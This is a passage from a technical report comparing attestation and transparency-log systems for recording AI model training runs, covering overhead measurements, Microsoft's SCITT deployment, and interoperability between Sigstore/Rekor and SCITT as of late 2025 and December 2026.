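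This is more precise than approving a program in general. Under SLSA, verifiers should similarly accept only certain pairs of signer and builder, but Laminator also limits the content of the claim. A relying party could apply the same kind of template to an in-toto predicate or to the payload of a SCITT statement. Duddu and colleagues hard-coded the templates in the prototype's verifier. They propose that endorsers issue the templates as certificates, which someone would then have to sign and distribute.

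Their format also lets a verifier combine claims from several enclaves. If one quote links a model to its training data and another links the same model to a test score, the verifier can merge them into one model card by matching the model's hash.

### The cost of measuring a run

Chantasantitam and colleagues measured how much time PAL\*M added to work on a machine that already used TDX. The times below are for datasets read from disk, except for the two inference tests, which use no large dataset. The increases are relative to the time without PAL\*M.

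| Task | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train GPT-2 on BookCorpus | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Test Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 12.6% |
| Answer 50 questions in a chat session with Llama-3.1-8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 12.8% |
| Answer one question with Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
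| Calculate statistics for BookCorpus | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |

These percentages are higher than the published ones because Chantasantitam and colleagues divide the added time by the new total instead of the original time. They describe the overhead as under 11% for common operations, although by their method the chat session reaches 11.4%. The difference hardly matters for training, because the overhead is small by either method.

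Hashing accounts for most of the extra time. Each record takes about 2.5 milliseconds, which is minor if the GPU spends 300 milliseconds training on it but substantial if the program only counts words. When GPT-2's dataset fitted in protected memory, one ordinary hash was enough, and the system added about three seconds to a run of almost seven hours. Producing the hardware evidence took around a second.

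Laminator's overhead was at most 0.32% for training, and its attestation step took between 15 and 31 milliseconds. But Duddu and colleagues trained without a GPU, and their slowest model, with about two million parameters, took more than 59 hours. Almost any fixed overhead looks negligible in a run that slow.

These tests give no reason to choose between COSE and DSSE on speed. Either envelope needs one signature over a small record, whereas the hashes have to cover the entire model and dataset. Atlas is a partial exception because its manifests caused most of its overhead, but its manifest software also tracked the running pipeline.

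### Trusting the platform instead of a TEE

In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) argue that a verifiable training record does not need a TEE. Their objections to TEEs are the cost of special hardware, dependence on its suppliers and past side-channel attacks on SGX and TDX. They propose instead a training platform that customers cannot program. A customer uploads a dataset, a model and settings, and the platform handles everything else.

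1. A worker downloads the inputs and trains the model in an isolated container.
2. It records the settings, the software environment and the results.
3. It hashes all the files and lists them in a signed in-toto link.
4. It writes and signs an AI bill of materials, a list of the model's components in the CycloneDX format, with a reference to the link.

An in-toto link, an older record format than the typed statement in the running example, lists the *materials* that went into a step and the *products* that came out. This is enough to connect a checkpoint to a dataset's hash, while the bill of materials describes the training in more detail. Vandendriessche and colleagues chose CycloneDX because other software can read it, and they criticise Atlas and Laminator for not using a standard bill of materials.

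The platform writes the record instead of the customer, which meets SLSA's expectation of a separate builder better than the running example does. But this makes the system less flexible: the prototype supports only TensorFlow, and only classification and regression on tables and images. Customers can't run their own training scripts, because code running on a worker could falsify the record.

Vandendriessche and colleagues tested the platform on a machine with a consumer graphics card. As the number of epochs increased from 5 to 100, mean training time rose from 13 to 231 seconds, while generating the bill of materials still took about 0.4 seconds. That was 3% of the shortest job and less than 0.2% of the longest. The records were small compared with the models and datasets.

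They say the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to files. Hashes and signatures should reveal a change made after training, but the threat evaluation is based on the design and reports no attempted attacks. They also acknowledge that a poisoned dataset in a valid format would pass, and that an attacker who escaped from a container could corrupt the process.

The platform signs everything with one key and has no public log. An operator colluding with a customer could issue a second record with a different dataset, and nobody would see both. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest Sigstore, Rekor and TEEs as future improvements. They expect a TEE to fit around the existing worker without changing the record's format. A TEE could also let customers run more of their own code, because a verifier could check what that code was.

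### Expected measurements in a SCITT log

Microsoft uses SCITT for a different problem, which is telling customers of a confidential cloud service what measurements to expect. Its service teams register the expected values in Signing Transparency, which runs on the CCF ledger. Microsoft's main concern is stolen signing keys. A thief could sign malicious software with a valid key, but customers would reject it unless the thief also registered it, and Microsoft or an auditor could notice the registration.

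The build pipeline extracts the measurements and puts them in a JSON payload. A signing service then signs the payload in a COSE envelope and submits it. Microsoft gives an example for each of two types of TEE:

| Content | AMD SEV-SNP container service | Intel SGX service |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Commit and branch | Commit and branch |
| Build | Identifier and number | Identifier and number |
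| What the TEE should load | Security policy and any signed policy fragments | Hash of the enclave's initial memory, hash of the key that signed the enclave, and hash of the enclave file |

The payload contains expected measurements but can't contain hardware evidence, because the build pipeline registers it before the service starts. The SEV-SNP example also has no field for the virtual machine's own launch measurement, so an auditor would need to get that value elsewhere. Microsoft presents the examples as starting points, and a team can add fields.

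Four claims accompany the payload in the envelope:

- The *issuer* combines the signing key's permitted use with the root certificate authority, so that a verifier can tell which Microsoft service made the statement.
- The *subject* is an identifier for the service or product, and should never change.
- The *security version number* is a whole number that goes up over time, which lets a policy reject old versions.
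- The *content type* gives the payload's format.

SCITT does not require a security version number, but one would suit a training container. If an auditor found a flaw in version 4 that let an administrator log in, relying parties could require version 5 or later without maintaining a list of bad hashes.

Microsoft's services expose their measurements through an interface, so an auditor can match the running software to its log entry. For an SGX service, the auditor can do this in four steps.

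1. Get the service's quote and the transparent statement for its current build.
2. Verify the quote's certificate chain, and check the statement's signature and receipt.
3. Compare the enclave measurement in the quote with the one in the payload.
4. Use the commit in the payload to find the source code and, if it is available, rebuild the enclave and compare the hashes.

A match in the third step shows that somebody registered this build, but not that the software is safe. Microsoft notes that its verification checks the integrity of the statement and does not inspect the payload's contents, so the last step matters to anyone who doesn't already trust the service team.

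A training developer could adapt this by registering the container's source commit and expected TDX measurements before a run. The relying party would then compare the later quote with that entry, knowing that the developer had not chosen the expected values afterwards to fit the evidence. The training claim would need its own statement, because Microsoft's payloads have no fields for a dataset, base model or checkpoint. Neither Microsoft nor the builders of the four prototypes describe a SCITT record of an attested training run.

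### Reasons for the choices

The builders made quite different choices about every layer above the hardware.

| System | Hardware evidence | Record | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas prototype | TDX | C2PA manifest | Modified Rekor |
| Atlas CLI, using Rekor | TDX, optional | C2PA manifest in DSSE | Public Rekor by default |
| Laminator | SGX | Model card fragment in JSON, with a quote | None |
| PAL\*M | TDX and H100 | TDX quote with a GPU token | None |
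| AIBoMGen | None | In-toto link and CycloneDX bill of materials | None |
| Microsoft's services | SEV-SNP or SGX, checked while the service runs | JSON payload in COSE | SCITT service |

Sigstore has a slight lead among the training systems, since Atlas uses Rekor and AIBoMGen's designers want to. The lead means little, because Rekor was already running as a free public service when the Atlas team built its prototype in early 2025, while SCITT was still a draft and became an RFC only in 2026. A team that wanted a working log had an obvious reason to choose Rekor, whatever it thought of COSE. Microsoft's reasons for choosing SCITT were also specific to its situation, since it already owned suitable ledger software and its employees had helped write the architecture.

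The research teams were also mostly trying to solve other problems. Duddu and colleagues wanted to prove properties of a model efficiently, and Chantasantitam and colleagues wanted to extend such proofs to large datasets and GPUs. Both teams could demonstrate their results with a bare attestation quote. Neither needed third-party software to accept the evidence years later, which is when an envelope and a log become useful.

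None of these teams put the same training claim in both envelopes and compared the results. In a fair test, independent developers would write a verifier for each envelope, using the same run and hardware evidence. Researchers could then measure how much code the developers needed and how often their verifiers accepted a quote from the wrong run. Atlas comes closest, because its team moved the same kind of manifest from a modified log to a public one, but they changed the envelope and dropped the hardware check at the same time.

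## How far software from the two systems works together

At the end of 2025, released software could put an in-toto statement inside a SCITT signed statement, and Sigstore's older log accepted COSE envelopes. Almost everything else needed custom code. The IETF has since published the central SCITT standards, but developers on the two sides have done little to connect their tools. As of December 2026, no known Sigstore client verifies a SCITT receipt, and no known SCITT library verifies a proof from Sigstore's Rekor log.

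For a lab with a training claim, "working together" could mean that one system's software carries the other's claim as a payload, accepts the other's envelope into its log, verifies the other's proof of logging, or applies the same policy to claims from both.

### Standards at the end of 2025 and now

The IETF steering group approved the SCITT architecture on October 1, 2025, and Birkholz and colleagues posted the final draft nine days later. The draft then waited for the RFC Editor, the office that prepares IETF standards for publication, until its authors began their last check in March 2026. The IETF's *Cluster-Wide AUTH48 Questions* shows that the editors handled it together with the receipt standard. Both have since been published as RFCs, the architecture in June. Implementers in late 2025 could therefore work from a stable architecture, although they could not yet cite it as an RFC.

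| Document | End of 2025 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SCITT architecture | Approved but unpublished | RFC 9943, June 2026 |
| COSE receipts | Unpublished draft | RFC 9942, 2026 |
| SCRAPI, the interface to a transparency service | Revision 6, December 29 | Revision 11, June 26, with the RFC Editor |
| Receipt profile for Microsoft's CCF ledger | Working group draft, adopted in November | Revision 6, October 22, due before the steering group on December 17 |
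| Receipt profile for Merkle mountain ranges, another log structure | Not yet a working group draft | First working group draft, November 21 |

The current status comes from the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the working group's document list.

During the steering group's review, Mohamed Boucadair asked what the SCITT architecture's abstract meant by "interoperability between different transparency services". The phrase remains in the abstract of the RFC that Birkholz and colleagues published. It refers to services that all follow SCITT and share its formats for statements and receipts, so it does not mean that a SCITT service will work with Sigstore.

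### One interface for SCITT services

The SCITT architecture does not specify how a client should contact a transparency service. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) defines a web interface for this, called SCRAPI. Its three mandatory functions are fetching the service's public keys, registering a signed statement and collecting the receipt.

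The interface was still changing in mid-2026. In May, Mike Bishop of the steering group objected that when a client checked on a pending registration, the service could redirect the client to the same address, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (2026). In revision 11, the service returns an empty success response until the receipt is ready.

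A client written for that revision would not have worked with the main open-source SCITT ledger as it stood a few months earlier. Microsoft's *scitt-ccf-ledger* includes a sample run from November 6, 2025, in which the client submits a statement and gets a transparent statement back about three seconds later. The steps compare as follows:

| Step | SCRAPI, revision 11 | Sample run of Microsoft's ledger |
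|---|---|---|
| Submit the statement | POST to `/entries` | POST to `/entries` |
| Ask whether registration has finished | GET the receipt's own address | GET `/operations/2.13` |
| Response while it is pending | 204 | 202 |
| Collect the result | The same address returns the receipt | GET `/entries/2.13/statement` returns the transparent statement |

Microsoft's implementation predates the revision, and the differences are small enough to fix in an afternoon. Microsoft also now refers to SCRAPI when it explains its service's status codes. Even so, a lab that wrote a SCITT client in 2025 will probably need to revise it.

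The SCITT architecture left open whether a service would accept a COSE hash envelope. The SCRAPI draft uses one as its example of a registration request, so a service that follows the example would accept it, though an operator could still refuse hash envelopes. This helps a lab that wants to register the hash of a Sigstore bundle.

### Carrying the other system's claims

A COSE tool can sign an in-toto statement as it would any other file, because SCITT accepts any payload. Microsoft's *CoseSignTool and the CoseHandler libraries* describes a released command-line tool that does this. By default, the tool adds the issuer and subject that SCITT requires, and a plugin connects it to Microsoft's transparency service.

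The tool derives the issuer from the signing certificate, but it sets the subject to "unknown.intent" unless the user supplies one. A lab that left this default would register demo-6 and demo-7 under the same subject, and a relying party looking for corrections to one model would find statements about both. The tool's documentation mentions neither in-toto nor DSSE, so the lab also needs other software to write the in-toto statement.

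Sigstore can carry SCITT data too. The developer can run Cosign's command for signing any file on a transparent statement with its receipt attached. The result is an ordinary Sigstore bundle, and Sigstore says that its Go, Java and Python clients can verify the bundles Cosign produces. These clients would confirm who signed the file and that Rekor logged the signature, but they would not open the COSE message or check the SCITT receipt inside it.

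Each system's tools could carry the other's output at the end of 2025 and still can. This requires no agreement between the two projects because each tool treats the other's output as a string of bytes. For the same reason, neither tool can detect when the claim it carries is malformed or has an invalid signature.

### COSE envelopes in Rekor

In January 2023, Zachary Newman told the SCITT working group that Sigstore's log was pluggable. He was describing version 1 of Rekor, which has separate entry types for different kinds of signed data. For each type, the server can parse the data and check the signature. Sigstore's *Pluggable Types* (2023) lists COSE envelopes, DSSE envelopes and in-toto attestations, and the copy distributed with version 1.5.0 still lists both kinds of envelope.

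A SCITT signed statement is a COSE message, so version 1 of Rekor should accept it. A COSE signature can also cover extra data that is not in the message, which could be an obstacle. According to Sigstore's *COSE Type Data Documentation* (2024), the uploader must also send this data to Rekor, which does not store it. The running example leaves this data empty, so the uploader has nothing extra to send.

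Rekor returns its own kind of proof, not a COSE receipt. The developer therefore gets a public log entry for the COSE signature but not a transparent statement, and a relying party that requires a SCITT receipt would still reject the claim.

Version 2 removed this option. It supports only two entry types: DSSE envelopes, and "hashedrekord", which consists of a hash, a signature, and a certificate or public key. The Sigstore project gave lack of use as one reason for dropping COSE and the other entry types.

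| What the client submits | Rekor version 1 | Rekor version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| COSE envelope | Accepted | Not accepted |
| In-toto entry type | Accepted, but Cosign stopped using it in August 2023 | Not accepted |
| DSSE envelope | Accepted | Accepted, though newer clients send only a hash |
| Hash with a signature | Accepted | Accepted |

The maintainers had wanted fewer types for some time. In Sigstore's *Proposal to deprecate unused Rekor kinds in public instance*, written when the public log held about 85 million entries, they proposed that the log stop accepting five rarely used types, which did not include COSE. One participant complained that the differences between types caused many subtle bugs in client software. The proposal advised developers to parse their data on their own machines and send Rekor a hash.

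*switch to uploading DSSE types to rekor instead of intoto* (bobcallaway, 2023) changed the Cosign client so that Rekor would keep hashes of the envelope and its payload but not the in-toto statement itself.

At the end of 2025, Sigstore's default public log, version 1, still accepted the COSE type, but Sigstore planned to move everyone to a log that did not. It has since decided to keep version 1 as the default for the foreseeable future, for reasons unrelated to demand for the COSE type, and has promised at least a year's notice before closing it to new entries. A lab could use the COSE type for a pilot, but should not build a system around it that has to last ten years.

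### A way around the missing COSE type

A developer could still log a COSE signature in Rekor version 2 by copying what Cosign now does with DSSE. Instead of sending the whole envelope, Cosign hashes the exact bytes that the signer signed and submits the hash with the signature. This requires version 3.1.0 or later, as NVIDIA notes in the instructions for its own releases. For the COSE version of the training claim, the steps would be:

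1. Rebuild the bytes that COSE signs, which are the list beginning with "Signature1".
2. Hash them with SHA-256.
3. Convert the signature from COSE's raw 64 bytes to DER, the encoding that Sigstore uses for this type of signature.
4. Send Rekor the hash, the converted signature and the signing certificate.

Moving a claim from one envelope to another usually requires a new signature. Here the run key does not have to sign again, because the signed bytes stay the same and only the signature's encoding changes. If the certificate came from Fulcio, a standard Sigstore client could verify the rebuilt bytes as an ordinary file.

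This is only a design, and neither Sigstore nor the SCITT working group documents such a tool. The relying party would need a small program to rebuild the signed bytes from the COSE message, and would have to trust the program to use the same message that the claim is later read from. In the running example, the lab would also have to replace its own authority's certificate with one from Fulcio before the run key signs, because the certificate is part of the signed header.

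### DSSE envelopes in a SCITT log

SCITT services have never had an entry type for DSSE, and RFC 9943 did not add one in 2026. Under SCRAPI, the client submits a COSE message labelled `application/cose`, and Microsoft's service returns an error for content types it does not support. A lab with a finished DSSE envelope therefore has to put the envelope, or its hash, inside a new COSE message and sign again.

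Because Microsoft's production service covers only its own products, an outside lab would have to run the open-source ledger. The quick-start version is easy to set up and runs on a machine without a TEE, but it switches off client authentication and applies a permissive policy. It is enough to test whether the ledger accepts an in-toto payload, but its receipts are not evidence that anyone protected the log.

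Using COSE does not automatically make software more compatible with in-toto. The Notary Project, which develops tools for signing container images, uses COSE or JWS, a JSON signing format, for its signatures. A feature request to the project lists the DSSE envelope as an obstacle to adopting in-toto attestations and calls for specifications and a reference implementation. It also lists size as a concern, because an attestation includes its payload and a component list for a Windows image can run to hundreds of megabytes. The request describes proposed work rather than a feature a lab can use. A COSE signature from the project's tools would need an issuer and a subject in its protected header to count as a SCITT signed statement.

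### Verifying the other log's proof

The two systems use the same arithmetic but different formats. Rekor and the standard tree in RFC 9942 combine SHA-256 hashes by the same rules, so one function can recompute the root from either kind of inclusion proof. A Sigstore bundle holds the proof as JSON, and the log signs a short text that includes its name, the number of entries and the root. A SCITT service writes the proof in CBOR and signs the root inside a COSE message.

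A third party cannot convert a Rekor proof into a COSE receipt, or the reverse, because the log's signature covers different bytes in each format and only the log's operator has the key to sign the other version. Sigstore could in principle issue COSE receipts for Rekor's existing tree, but it did not mention such a plan in its announcements about version 2. Until an operator does this, a relying party with claims in both logs needs two verifiers.

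A relying party may need more than one SCITT verifier, because receipts come in more than one type. The Python library *scitt-cose*, from action-state-group, verifies statements and receipts from any SCITT service that uses the standard tree. It reads the tree type from the receipt's protected header and rejects any other type. It therefore rejects every receipt from Microsoft's service, the best-known SCITT implementation, which uses the separate CCF type. Rejecting these receipts is safer than accepting proofs the library cannot check, but relying parties then need other software that supports CCF. The profile for Merkle mountain ranges will add another type for developers to support.

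The relying party also has to manage two sets of log keys. Sigstore's clients update its trusted root automatically, and Sigstore strongly advises against hard-coding the address of a version 2 log, since it replaces those logs regularly. Under SCRAPI, each SCITT service publishes its keys at a fixed address and may stop listing old ones after a reasonable delay. Birkholz and colleagues require relying parties to keep any key they may need later. Someone with a receipt signed by a retired key can ask the service for a new receipt for the same entry, signed with a current key, if the service still exists.

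### One policy for claims from both

Suppose the hospital that checks each model's signer, builder and dataset receives one model with a Sigstore bundle and another with a SCITT transparent statement. If both contain SLSA provenance in an in-toto statement, the hospital can use the same builder and dataset rules for both models, because the rules apply to the same JSON fields.

The hospital cannot do this with existing software alone. Most policy engines are built to take a DSSE envelope as input, so someone has to write an adapter that verifies the COSE signature and the receipt, removes the COSE envelope and passes on the statement. The adapter also has to report who signed the claim and when it entered the log. Each system needs its own rules for this, because the two identify signers and date entries differently. If the hospital requires a claim to predate June 1, the adapter must reject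 a SCITT receipt that has no timestamp.

A lab could make this easier by putting a Fulcio certificate in the COSE header, so that both claims carry the same identity. The transparency service would then have to accept Fulcio's root, and the lab would have to register the statement during the ten minutes the certificate is valid or persuade the operator to accept it later with a trusted timestamp.

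Registration policies are even less portable than the hospital's rules. Birkholz and colleagues do not define the contents of these policies in SCRAPI, which specifies only how a service reports the outcome. Two services can therefore use the same interface, yet one may accept a training claim that the other rejects. The draft does forbid a service from basing its decision on unsigned information, such as the web address to which the client sent the statement. If an operator wants to apply special rules to training claims, the marker that identifies those claims must be in the signed header or the payload. This is a reason to repeat the in-toto predicate type in the COSE header.

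### Tests and bridges

Each side tests its own software fairly well. Sigstore maintains a conformance suite for its clients and updated it for Rekor version 2. On the SCITT side, action-state-group checks its Python library against several outside references:

- A separate verifier written in Go checks the statements and receipts that the library produces, confirms that it gets the same root, and rejects altered copies.
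- An unrelated COSE library verifies the Python library's statements and produces others for it to verify.
- The Merkle code has to reproduce published test values for Certificate Transparency, and the signature code has to verify an example from the IETF's COSE working group.

The Go verifier belongs to the same project, so its agreement is weaker evidence than that of the outside COSE library. The project also documents that the library python-cwt put the CWT claims in header field 13 instead of the correct field, 15. A SCITT service looking in field 15 would find no issuer or subject and would have to refuse the statement, even with a valid signature.

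The SCITT community's API emulator, an older tool for testing clients, is no longer suitable. Its maintainers archived it in November 2024, and its receipts use a format that predates RFC 9942. An individual IETF draft published on November 15, 2026 contains a newer set of test cases for identifying signed statements.

There is no known public test in which SCITT and Sigstore software process the same signed claim, and no released bridge between their logs apart from the COSE entry type in Rekor version 1. The closest thing to a new bridge is a design for recording what AI agents do. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each online service an agent uses sign a COSE record of the request, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a transparency log. The first version of the protocol, Sello, names Rekor as its reference log.

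Sello's dependence on Rekor causes practical problems. The owner finds records by searching for a value in the COSE header, but Rekor does not index such values, so Figuera expects that searching may need extra infrastructure. Sello also uses the time the log added an entry to decide whether a stolen key signed it. Rekor version 2 has no COSE type, no search index and no signed timestamps of its own, so moving to it would require changes to all three parts of the design. Figuera measured Sello with a mock log on a laptop and found that creating and checking records is fast, but did not test whether the public Rekor would handle them. Figuera put Sello's adoption in 2026 at zero.

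Interest in SCITT for AI agents is growing. By late November 2026, 15 of the 39 related drafts on the IETF's list had "agent" in their titles, including one marked as discontinued. None had "training", "in-toto" or "Sigstore" in its title. These are individual drafts, so the count reflects their writers' interest more than actual use.

### Results by date

In the table, "custom code" means a competent developer could do the task with existing formats but would have to write and maintain the connecting software.

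| Task | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Put an in-toto statement in a SCITT signed statement | Worked, under an approved draft | Works, under RFC 9943 |
| Sign a SCITT transparent statement as a file with Cosign | Worked | Works |
| Log a COSE envelope in Rekor version 1 | Supported in the default public log | Still supported, and version 1 is still the default |
| Log a COSE envelope in Rekor version 2 | Did not work from the log's launch on October 6, 2025 | Does not work; logging the signature with a hash needs custom code |
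| Submit a DSSE envelope directly to a SCITT service | Did not work | Does not work |
| Register a DSSE envelope inside a new COSE signature | Registration worked; checking the inner signature needed custom code | Unchanged |
| Verify a SCITT receipt with a Sigstore client | No known support | No known support |
| Verify a Rekor proof with a SCITT library | No known support | No known support |
| Use one client with every SCITT service | Custom code, with SCRAPI at revision 6 | Custom code for services that do not yet follow revision 11 |
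| Apply one policy to claims from both systems | Custom code | Custom code |
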